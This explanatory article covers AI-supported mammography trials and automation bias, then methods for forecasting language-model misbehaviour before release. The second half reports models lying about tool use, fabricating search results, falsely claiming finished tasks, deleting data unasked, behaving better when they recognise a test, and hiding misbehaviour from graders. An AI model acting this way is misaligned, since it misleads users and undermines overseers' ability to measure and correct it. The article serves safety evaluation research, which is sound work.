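The trial used Transpara 1.7.0, made by the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical. Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, calibrated so that about a tenth of examinations would get each score. The figures below come from the first 40,000 women in the AI group.

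| Risk score | Radiologists | Share of women | Cancers found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 7 | One | 76% | 6 |
| 8 or 9 | One | 16% | 30 |
| 10 | Two | 7% | 208 |

(The software gave no score in 0.8% of cases. Two radiologists read those mammograms in the usual way.)

For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists first read the images without the marks and turned them on at the end, but they could see the risk score from the start. Lång and colleagues wanted the score to influence radiologists, and expected them to recall fewer healthy women when they knew cancer was unlikely and to miss fewer cancers when they knew it was likely. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* describes a similar influence as a possible side effect of sorting images by risk, because radiologists may change their threshold without noticing.

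The radiologists always made the final decision. They were instructed to recall women the AI flagged as being in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 39% of the flagged women.

The AI gave its highest score to 85% of the cancers in the table, but the table includes only cancers that somebody found. If the AI gave a cancer a score of 3 and the only radiologist reading the mammogram missed it, that cancer is not in the table. The table can therefore make the AI's sorting look better than it was, which is why the trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers.

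### A margin of 20%

A computer assigned each woman to a group after her mammogram, and neither she nor the person taking the images knew which group she was in. The radiologists did know, and they rolled a die before each session to decide which group's images to read.

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by no more than an agreed margin. The researchers set the margin at 20% more interval cancers, weighing the extra cancers against the reading time saved. This threshold is based on present practice but allows a somewhat worse result.

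Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. That is 82 cancers among 53,043 women and 93 among 52,872, so the risk ratio is:

(82 / 53,043) / (93 / 52,872) = 0.88

There were therefore 12% fewer interval cancers with AI. Statisticians usually calculate the uncertainty from the logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error is about √(1/82 + 1/93) = 0.1515. Dividing and multiplying the ratio by e^(1.96 × 0.1515), or 1.346, gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18.

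The upper end is below 1.20, so AI-supported reading met the threshold. But the interval also includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. The true effect could be a 35% fall or an 18% rise. The same calculation with other numbers shows how the verdict depends on the data:

| Interval cancers with AI (93 without) | Ratio | 95% confidence interval | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
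| 65 (hypothetical) | 0.70 | 0.51 to 0.96 | Better |
| 82 (actual) | 0.88 | 0.65 to 1.18 | Non-inferior, but not shown to be better |
| 84 (hypothetical) | 0.90 | 0.67 to 1.21 | Not shown to be non-inferior |
| 93 (hypothetical) | 1.00 | 0.75 to 1.33 | Not shown to be non-inferior |

The study would have failed its test if the AI group had had two more interval cancers. It would have failed even if the two groups had had equal numbers, because 106,000 women would then have been too few to rule out a 20% increase.

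*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, is favourable to AI-supported reading but notes that the 12% reduction was not statistically significant. Such a result is easy to misread. A radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) calls the same reduction a clinically relevant improvement.

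The choice of a 20% margin is a value judgment. An increase of that size would mean about 35 more interval cancers per 100,000 women screened. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings, which may justify that risk if they spend the saved time on patients who need it, but the harm would fall on the women screened rather than on the radiologists.

### More cancers found

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, report that radiologists found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it. Sensitivity is the share of all cancers that screening finds, where "all" means those found at screening plus the interval cancers:

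- With AI: 338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5%
- Without AI: 262 / (262 + 93) = 73.8%

This difference was statistically significant. False alarms hardly changed, at 772 with AI and 765 without.

However, screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, and the group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. AI may have found many of the other 65 earlier than the next screening would have. Some may be overdiagnosed. Sensitivity cannot distinguish between these, because detecting an overdiagnosed cancer also raises it.

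The types of cancer found give some indication of whether the extra detections were overdiagnosis. After the first results in 2023, an expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said that similar grades and subtypes of cancer in both groups would lessen fears of overdiagnosis. Hernström and colleagues later published this breakdown. Of the 76 extra cancers found with AI, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ. The lowest grade of the main in situ type did not increase, which is reassuring. But among invasive cancers, the lowest grade increased the most, from 67 to 100, and these cancers tend to grow slowly.

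The next round of screening should help show whether AI mostly found cancers earlier. If it did, fewer cancers should turn up in the AI group in that round.

### The interim checks

The researchers could not wait years to find out whether the AI was causing radiologists to miss cancers, so they planned a safety check once 80,000 women had joined. They decided beforehand that they could stop the trial if radiologists using AI found only 3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with about 5 in the existing programme. Radiologists found 6.1 per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, so the trial continued. Lång and colleagues concluded that the procedure was safe and that screening programmes could consider using it to reduce radiologists' workload.

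The minimum cancer detection rate was low. A rate of 4 per 1,000 would have given a confidence interval of about 3.4 to 4.7, well above the minimum, even though radiologists would have been missing one in five of the cancers they normally find. The comparison with the control group is much better evidence that detection had not fallen. The check also came late, after about three-quarters of the women had had their mammograms. The researchers also monitored the overall recall rate throughout the trial. It was a cruder measure but was available sooner, and a drop could mean that radiologists were missing cancers.

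The human-AI system may also have changed during the trial. At the interim check, radiologists had found 20% more cancers with AI than without, and by the end they had found 29% more. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists learned to work with the software and perhaps came to trust it more. The rise from 20% to 29% could also be due to chance. If the explanation is right, though, the human-AI system improved without any change to the AI.

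### Why testing the AI alone is not enough

Earlier studies had run the same version of Transpara on old mammograms with known outcomes. It gave its highest score to 45% of the cancers that later became interval cancers. In the trial, the number of interval cancers was 12% lower, which may not reflect a real reduction. A high score can only help prevent an interval cancer if a radiologist looks at the image, agrees that something is wrong and recalls the woman.

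How radiologists use the AI also matters. Hernström and colleagues cite two earlier studies, from Sweden and Hungary, in which adding AI increased detection by only 4% to 5%. Radiologists in those studies used different software and saw its results at a different stage.

Trials also contain too few AI errors of any one kind to show how radiologists respond to them, but researchers can produce the errors deliberately. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each one a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a suggestion that was supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

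| Experience | Number of radiologists | Accuracy, correct suggestion | Accuracy, wrong suggestion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but accuracy still fell by nearly half among the most experienced radiologists. These figures do not measure how often radiologists make such mistakes in practice, because real screening software should be wrong much less often, and choosing the wrong category is not the same as missing a cancer.

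Average accuracy can hide the problem. If the suggestions were wrong in only 2% of cases, the very experienced radiologists' overall accuracy would be 81.6%, barely below the 82.3% they reach with correct suggestions. Almost all the harm would fall on the few patients for whom the AI's suggestion was wrong.

### When the AI finds nothing

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial AI with ten readers from England's screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read the same 60 cases twice, first without the AI and then with it six weeks later. The cases included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. Readers found a median of 71% of these on their own but only 39% with the AI, even though any memory of the cases should have helped them the second time.

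Eye tracking gave a possible reason. When the AI had missed a cancer, readers' eyes stopped on the image slightly less often than without AI, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47. Readers did better with false alarms, correctly clearing 39% of the healthy women's images that the AI had wrongly marked, up from 21% without AI.

This was a small study with unusually difficult cases, and the readers had little experience of working with AI. But it shows why an assessor cannot test a radiologist and an AI separately and combine the results. Suppose an AI misses 15 of every 100 cancers. Based on the readers' 71% detection rate without AI, an assessor would expect them to miss about four of those 15. At their 39% detection rate with AI, they would miss about nine.

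Taib and colleagues recommend setting the software's threshold so that it misses fewer cancers, since readers are better at dismissing false alarms. But more marks take more time to read. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 seconds with four or more.

Experience protects people more in some tasks than in others. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false alarms strongly influenced inexperienced readers, who rated 63% of the cases as unremarkable without AI but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both with and without AI.

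What the experimenters measure also matters. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a test in which trainee doctors received wrong risk estimates from an AI. In 19.4% of the cases they categorized correctly, they still followed the AI's mistake when deciding what to do with the patient. A study that recorded only the category would have missed these errors.

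### Do any remedies work?

*AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, suggests showing radiologists how confident the AI is, teaching them how it reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions. These ideas are plausible, but Dratsch and colleagues did not test them.

Filippo Pesapane, a radiologist in Milan, and his colleagues tested whether showing radiologists a heatmap of the areas that influenced the AI makes them less likely to follow its wrong recommendations. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six radiologists each read 200 examinations three times, first alone, then with AI, and finally with AI and a heatmap. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category. When the AI's advice came first, the radiologists followed the wrong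 recommendation in 36.1% of cases without the heatmap and 17.8% with it. In the least experienced group, the rate fell from 41.7% to 20.0%.

This is encouraging, but the study probably overstates the benefit. Everyone used the heatmaps last, so practice may explain part of the improvement. And if the heatmaps still reflected the AI's original reading, they would have contradicted the altered recommendations, whereas when an AI misses a cancer in practice, its heatmap may not mark the cancer either.

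Radiologists can also form an opinion before seeing the AI's advice. In the MASAI trial, radiologists did this before seeing the AI's marks, but everyone in the AI group used the same procedure, so the trial cannot show how much the delay helped. In Pesapane's study, radiologists who gave their own answer first still changed it to match a wrong recommendation in 33.9% of cases.

Lång and colleagues argue that the AI did not cause harmful automation bias in MASAI, because false alarms did not increase. But missed cancers must be counted too, since Taib's readers gave fewer false alarms with AI and missed more cancers. The interval cancers in MASAI are better evidence, and they suggest that any such harm was no greater than the benefit. However, people tend to watch a reliable machine less closely over time, as Uber's test drives showed, and Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists may come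 to rely on AI too much.

### The Epic sepsis model

Many hospitals have adopted AI with much less evidence. Epic, an American electronic health records company, supplied hundreds of hospitals with a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

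They used the AUC, the usual measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk. It is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but in Michigan it was 0.63.

At an alert threshold within the range Epic recommended:

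- The model would have raised an alert in 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total.
- Only 843 of these patients had sepsis, so about seven in eight alerts were false alarms.
- It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67%.
- It identified 183 patients with sepsis whose doctors had not given them antibiotics in time. These are the patients an early warning is meant to help, and they made up 7% of all those with sepsis.

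Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model as a hospital should before using it. A different threshold could have reduced false alarms or missed cases, but not both, and would not have changed the AUC.

In 2022 Epic released a revised model and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data first. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) is a further study of Michigan patients, from 2018 to 2020. The AUC was 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, but doctors had already started tests or treatment for some of these patients. For predictions made before those tests or treatment began, the AUC was 0.47, no better than chance. The model seems to have relied partly on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. These results do not show how well the revised model works,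 because the data are older than its release.

### Silent trials

A silent trial lets a hospital find such problems before an AI affects anyone's care. The AI receives live data about current patients and makes predictions, but the staff treating those patients do not see the predictions. Researchers later compare them with what happened. Unlike a test on old records, a silent trial shows whether the data arrive in time and in the right format, and whether the AI works on the hospital's current patients.

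*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that used ultrasound images to predict which babies with swollen kidneys had a blockage. Its AUC was 0.90 during development but 0.50 in the first silent trial. The patients' ages, the proportion with a problem in the left or right kidney, and the image format had all changed. After the team corrected for these differences, its AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent datasets.

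A silent trial can't show how radiologists respond to the AI, because they never see its output. For example, it would not reveal that they search an image less carefully when the AI has marked nothing. Before the trial starts, the hospital should also settle the ethical question of what to do if the AI flags a cancer that the radiologists missed.

A silent trial is a good, cheap way to reject a bad model, but it doesn't replace a trial of the whole system.

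### When the software changes

MASAI enrolled its first woman in April 2021 and published its main result in January 2026. By then ScreenPoint had released newer versions of Transpara. A fair criticism of such trials is that they take years and evaluate software that hospitals may no longer use.

Trials can report in stages. MASAI published its safety check in August 2023 and its detection results in February 2025, giving screening programmes useful evidence well before the final result.

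Researchers can also run new software on old images. Lång and colleagues planned to store the trial's mammograms to test updated versions against the known outcomes. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* made a similar comparison with data from Norway's screening programme. Version 2.1 gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7, the version used in MASAI. For interval cancers, the percentages were almost the same, at 44.5% and 45.0%.

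This is good evidence that the newer version is no worse at sorting images. But under MASAI's rules, it would also change the radiologists' work. The share of those cancers left for a single reader would fall by half, from 12.9% to 6.5%. In MASAI, radiologists found about one cancer in every 1,000 images that they read alone, and with the new version they might find one in 2,000. People may search less carefully for something they find so rarely, and rerunning old images cannot test whether they do.

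Each hospital should also regularly test its AI on a separate set of cases that represents its own patients, as Paola Clauser, a radiologist at the Medical University of Vienna, recommends. She warns that radiologists used to a good system may overlook a change in its performance after an update to the AI or to the X-ray machine (Hall, 2026, *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*).

Regulators now have a procedure for updates that developers can foresee. In the United States, a manufacturer can include a "predetermined change control plan" in its application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make, how it will test them and what risks they carry. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can release those updates without a new application, provided they pass the agreed tests. The FDA finalised its guidance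 on these plans for AI in December 2024. The EU AI Act similarly does not require a new assessment for changes that the provider specified in advance and the original assessment covered, though the Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet.

This is a sensible compromise because the manufacturer must commit to its tests before seeing the results. However, if those tests cover only the software, an update can pass them and still make radiologists less careful. A plan that allowed each new version to cause up to 20% more interval cancers than the one before could also permit a 73% increase after three updates (1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.73). Comparing every version with the original double reading would prevent this compounding.

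England has begun a larger trial, EDITH, which will cost £10 million and involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reported in December that recruitment had begun. If EDITH divided the women into two equal groups, and interval cancers were as common as in MASAI's control group, then equal numbers of interval cancers in both groups would rule out an increase of more than about 12%. The same result in MASAI would not have ruled out an increase of 33%.

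## Forecasting how language models will behave after release

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to test language models, similar to a hospital's silent trial. The company, which makes ChatGPT, takes messages from past conversations and has an unreleased model answer them. It uses the answers to forecast how often the model will misbehave in real use, for example by inventing the result of a web search.

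This works only for misbehaviour common enough to appear in the sample. Rarer failures need other methods, because tests can miss them and they can still occur in use. Jones, Tong and colleagues point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) that safety tests typically use hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day.

### Why a small test misses rare failures

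Suppose a model gives a dangerous reply to one query in a million, so p = 0.000001. The chance that n independent queries all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the chance of at least one dangerous reply is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For small p, (1 − p)ⁿ is very nearly e^(−np), where np is the expected number of dangerous replies.

- In 1,000 test queries, np is 0.001. The chance of seeing the failure is 1 − e^(−0.001), or about 0.1%.
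- In 10 million real queries, np is 10. The chance is 1 − e^(−10), or about 99.995%.

The developer would almost certainly miss the failure, but users would almost certainly encounter it, probably about ten times. By the rule of three, 1,000 clean replies only support a failure rate below 3 in 1,000. At a billion queries a day, this model would give about 1,000 dangerous replies daily.

### Replaying past conversations

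OpenAI calls its method Deployment Simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, set out five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and remove identifying details. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, so that the old model's reply is gone.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
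3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
4. Fix the list of misbehaviours and the instructions for a grader, which is another language model. The grader labels every reply, and the share it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same grader on real conversations and compare the two rates.

If the grader flags 20 of 200,000 replayed replies, for example, the forecast is 10 per 100,000.

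Ordinary safety tests use prompts chosen for their difficulty, so their failure rates are a poor guide to how often a model will fail in everyday use. A random sample of real conversations contains easy and difficult messages in roughly the proportions that users send them.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four models released between August 2025 and March 2026 (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4). All were the "Thinking" versions, which reason in writing before they answer. The study tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involved disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

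Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind. The team registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the model's release, then improved the method and registered a new set on 20 April. The new set came after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates, so nobody could have fitted the forecasts to them. The team made the GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 forecasts retrospectively.

### How accurate the forecasts were

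The easiest thing to forecast is whether a misbehaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the replay with a baseline that OpenAI already used in its safety reports, a set of challenging prompts taken from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. They tested both methods on nine kinds of disallowed content across three changes of model. The real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%) and the challenging prompts in 7 (54%).

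The difference is clear but comes from a small sample. The two methods gave different results in only five cases, three of which concerned extremist content. No model had failed any of the challenging prompts on extremism, so the baseline predicted no change, and the researchers counted that prediction as wrong.

The 92% also covers only rates that turned out to change a lot, and a developer can't know before release which rates will. Over all 27 comparisons, the replay was right 20 times (74%) and the challenging prompts 16 times (59%).

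Forecasting the rate itself is harder. OpenAI gives a median error of 1.5 times, which means that a typical forecast for a real rate of 10 per 100,000 would be about 15 or 6.7. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4:

| Flagged replies per 100,000 | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
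| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The replay was most accurate in the first row, where it predicted almost exactly that lying about tools, which includes inventing search results, would become three times as common. In the last row, its forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low. A developer who trusted that forecast would have expected the behavior almost to disappear, but it tripled.

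A much cheaper forecast is to assume that nothing will change. Williams and colleagues had predicted that the replay would beat this, and it did not. It was closer for 11 of the 20 misbehaviours, but its average score was no better. (An early version of the comparison looked more favourable, partly because someone had copied the old rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7. The team found the error and corrected it.)

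The replay did better on large changes, which matter most. It beat the no-change forecast for 8 of the 11 misbehaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But nobody knows in advance which misbehaviours will change this much. For now, a forecast of a large change is a good reason to investigate, but the forecast figure itself is not reliable.

### Where the worst errors came from

A forecast can fail because users' messages change after the release, or because the replay does not reproduce the conditions of real use. To separate these causes, the researchers used GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations. The model and the messages were the same as in real use, so any remaining difference had to come from the replay itself.

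This was the main cause of the largest errors. With a perfect replay, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main fault was that the replay ran the model through different software from the live service. OpenAI says it has since fixed this. If so, later forecasts should be considerably better.

### The new misbehaviour

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something. This first appeared with GPT-5.1 and was the only significant new kind of misbehaviour the researchers knew of in these releases. They later ran the search for new misbehaviour on a replay of GPT-5.1 and found calculator hacking, so the method would have revealed the problem before release.

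Encouragingly, the search found a misbehaviour that nobody had listed, which is hard to do with the hazard analysis methods described earlier. But this is only one success, and the misbehaviour was fairly common.

For GPT-5.4, the search found nothing new in about 700,000 real conversations. Williams and colleagues calculate that this rules out new misbehaviour more common than about 1 in 35,000. At that rate, the sample should contain about 20 examples, and the chance of fewer than ten is about 0.5%. The calculation assumes that the search always finds a misbehaviour that occurs at least ten times, and one success is not enough to show that it does.

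### Simulating the tools

An agent is a model that carries out tasks with tools, such as programs that edit files or send network requests. Its conversations are harder to replay because each step depends on what the tools return, and the files may have changed since the original task. Running an unreleased agent on live systems could also cause the harm that the testers want to prevent, as happened in several safety tests in 2026.

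OpenAI's solution is to simulate the tools with a second language model. When the agent tries to run a command, this model generates a plausible response. It has access to the original conversation, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of earlier tool responses, and network services that it can read but not change.

The researchers tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI's own staff. They showed a third model the real and simulated continuations of a task and asked which was real. If the model could not tell them apart, it would choose the simulated one half the time. It chose the simulated one in 11.6% of cases when the simulator had none of these aids and in 49.5% when it had all of them.

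The 49.5% may be slightly too high, because the researchers had adjusted the instructions for both the simulator and the judge over eight rounds. In later tests with newer models, the judge chose the simulated version about 42% of the time.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a forecast of this kind that came true. The replay indicated that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that series, would take seriously misaligned actions more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI defines these as actions that "a reasonable user would likely not anticipate and strongly object to", such as deleting cloud data without asking. Monitoring showed an increase of similar size when staff started using the model. The test was slightly easier than it sounds because some of the replayed tasks came from staff already using an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

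### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability or tendency to recognise that it is being tested. A model that recognises this may behave better than it would in real use, as a forklift supervisor might when they know assessors are watching.

Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own conversations and asked whether each came from real use or a test. It classified 5.4% of the real conversations and 5.1% of the replayed ones as tests. For ordinary safety and ability tests, the figure was between 98.9% and 100%. Their format often revealed that they were tests, for example because they read like exam questions.

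The researchers also searched the model's written reasoning for thoughts about graders, rewards or monitoring. These appeared in 0.12% of real conversations but in 62% to 76% of samples from tests designed to reveal misaligned behaviour. In replays of real conversations, the rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the real rate. On this evidence, replaying real conversations almost removes this difference between tests and real use for chat.

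Replay was less successful with a newer model working as an agent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original conversations.

This makes the main result harder to interpret. Astra received 34 flags for seriously misaligned behaviour and Sol received 73. A split this uneven would be very unlikely if both models were equally likely to be flagged. But Astra might have behaved better because it suspected it was being tested. OpenAI checked this by looking only at tasks where neither model's reasoning showed awareness of being tested, and Astra still received about 57% fewer flags.

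That check is useful, but it only excludes awareness that the model wrote down. OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information than earlier models' reasoning. The grader uses this reasoning to decide what to flag, so flags could have fallen partly because it misses more misbehaviour. Very destructive actions should be visible without the reasoning, but a lie about whether work is finished may not be.

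### Predicting the worst query from a small test

According to OpenAI, its method cannot measure misbehaviour that occurs in fewer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. Most of the samples contained about 200,000 conversations, so a failure at that rate would appear once on average and often not at all. Yet a billion messages would contain about 5,000 such failures.

Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI developer Anthropic, try to forecast failures that never appear in the test. Because a language model can answer the same query differently each time, they measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This shows how close the query came to a failure. If a model answers a query safely 999 times in 1,000, a test that asks once will probably record a pass, but the elicitation probability is 0.1%.

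Much of the danger in a large deployment comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. To predict these, the researchers use extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Engineers use it to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. The method first converts each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

For the highest scores, the theory suggests a nearly straight-line relationship with the logarithm of the number of queries. If one query in n has a score of ψ or more, then:

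ln(1/n) = aψ + b

The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line.

Here is an invented example with only two points. In a test of 1,000 queries, the top 1 in 100 have an elicitation probability of at least 0.0001, which gives a score of −2.220. The single worst query has a probability of 0.001 and a score of −1.933. The line through these points has a ≈ −8.0 and b ≈ −22.4. For the worst of 100,000 queries, ln(1/100,000) is −11.5, so:

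ψ = (−11.5 + 22.4) / (−8.0) ≈ −1.36

Converting back gives p = e^(−e^1.36), or about 0.02.

| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst query |
| --- | --- |
| 1,000 (tested) | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 180 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 50 |

A developer who saw no failures in the test would learn that, in a deployment 100 times larger, somebody will probably send a query that makes the model fail about once in 50 tries.

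Jones and colleagues tested this mostly on requests for information about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to predict the worst result from 10,000 to 90,000. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst result from 90,000, that figure rose to 86%.

Forecasts from the line through the highest scores were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, and were too low in 34% of cases. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores was off by an average factor of about 250 and was too low in 72% of cases. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous because they give developers false confidence.

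The same method works on accidental failures as well as on requests from people who may well intend harm, such as asking how to make a poison. In another experiment, a model wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as telling an assistant to help with medical or sales questions. The researchers then forecast the highest probability that any of these would make Claude, Anthropic's model, choose a misaligned answer to a multiple-choice question, such as resisting shutdown. The forecasts were off by an average of 5 percentage points, or 14 when no instructions in the test had pushed the probability above one half. However, a multiple-choice answer is a weak guide to what a model does when it can act freely.

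In these experiments, the researchers also drew both kinds of query from the same source for the test and the simulated deployment, so they did not test what happens when real users ask different things.

### Sampling from a model altered to misbehave

Measuring a small elicitation probability takes a lot of computing. If a harmful reply occurs once in 10,000 tries, 500 tries have a 95% chance of producing none. To save time, Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, although a model could say the same thing in many other ways.

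*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling instead. The researchers alter a copy of the model so that it misbehaves often, collect its harmful replies, and correct for the alteration. The developers of ACAS X used much the same method for dangerous aircraft encounters.

The researchers alter the copy using a technique called activation steering. They measure the average difference between the model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, and add that difference to the copy's activity while it writes. They then weight each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered copy. They can calculate both probabilities for any text.

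Suppose a query has only two possible harmful replies. (The numbers are invented.) The researchers take 500 samples from the altered model:

| Harmful reply | Probability, original model | Probability, altered model | Times in 500 samples | Weight | Times × weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.00008 | 0.15 | 75 | 0.00053 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.00002 | 0.05 | 25 | 0.00040 | 0.01 |

The estimate is (0.04 + 0.01) / 500 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000, which is correct. Adding up the second column would have been easier here because there are only two possible replies. But a real model can write a harmful reply in too many ways to list, and sampling finds the ones that matter.

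On five small, openly available models, Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling to get the same result. They also used their method for two behaviors that can harm people without anyone intending it, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and making up facts.

The study also shows that testing only one reply per query can be misleading. One model, Llama-3.1-8B, answered only 1.6% of 313 harmful questions when the researchers took its most likely reply. When they drew 10,000 replies to each question, it answered 74% of them at least once.

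Wording matters just as much. The researchers had another model reword 309 of the questions in 25 ways each, without trying to trick anyone. The probability that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful reply to one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes was about 1 in a million, but it was 19% for one rewording with the same meaning. Even if the other 24 rewordings were completely safe, someone who picked one of the 25 at random each time would get a harmful reply about once in 130 tries. A very precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor forecast of how the model will behave when people phrase the question differently.

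Estimates based on many wordings of a question are more accurate. Angell and colleagues used 30% of the reworded questions to predict the worst results on the remaining 70%, with good accuracy. But they split the rewordings at random, so most of the remaining questions were new versions of ones already in the 30%. Predicting results on a new topic would be harder.

The method also requires access to the model's internal workings, which outsiders don't have for ChatGPT or Claude. The researchers have so far tried it only on single replies from models that don't reason before answering.

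### When past conversations are a poor guide

A replay assumes that people will use the new model much as they used the old one. But a better model attracts harder tasks. Suppose 5% of conversations are long coding tasks, in which the model misbehaves 100 times per 100,000 replies, and the rest have a rate of 10. (These numbers are invented too.) The overall rate is:

0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 10 = 14.5

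If the new model is so good at coding that long tasks rise to 30% of conversations, the rate becomes 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 10 = 37. The forecast would be too low by a factor of 2.5, even if it was exactly right for each kind of task.

Rates can also change a lot without a new model. Williams and colleagues found that the typical week-to-week variation within a release was larger than the typical change between releases. Some of this variation came from other adjustments OpenAI made during that time. The researchers now think it would be better to replay only the most recent conversations.

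The ChatGPT study left out business accounts, conversations with file attachments, software that uses the models directly, and everyone who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. A company's customer service bot may therefore fail in ways that never occur in this sample.

The method also replays only one reply at a time, whereas in real use a person reacts to the reply and the model then reacts to the person. Early experiments with several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts, but the method could still miss harm that builds up slowly. One tracked behaviour, encouraging unhealthy emotional dependence on the model, seems likely to develop over many turns. Its forecast rate for GPT-5.4 was 10.6 per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 32.1.

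### From a flagged reply to a harm

Graders make mistakes, and even a small error rate matters when the behaviour is rare. If 10 replies in 100,000 are harmful and the grader wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 of the others, it will flag about 20 replies, half of them false alarms. GPT-5.5 scored poorly for hateful content on OpenAI's challenging prompts, and OpenAI traced the score to requests to translate hateful text, which its rules allow.

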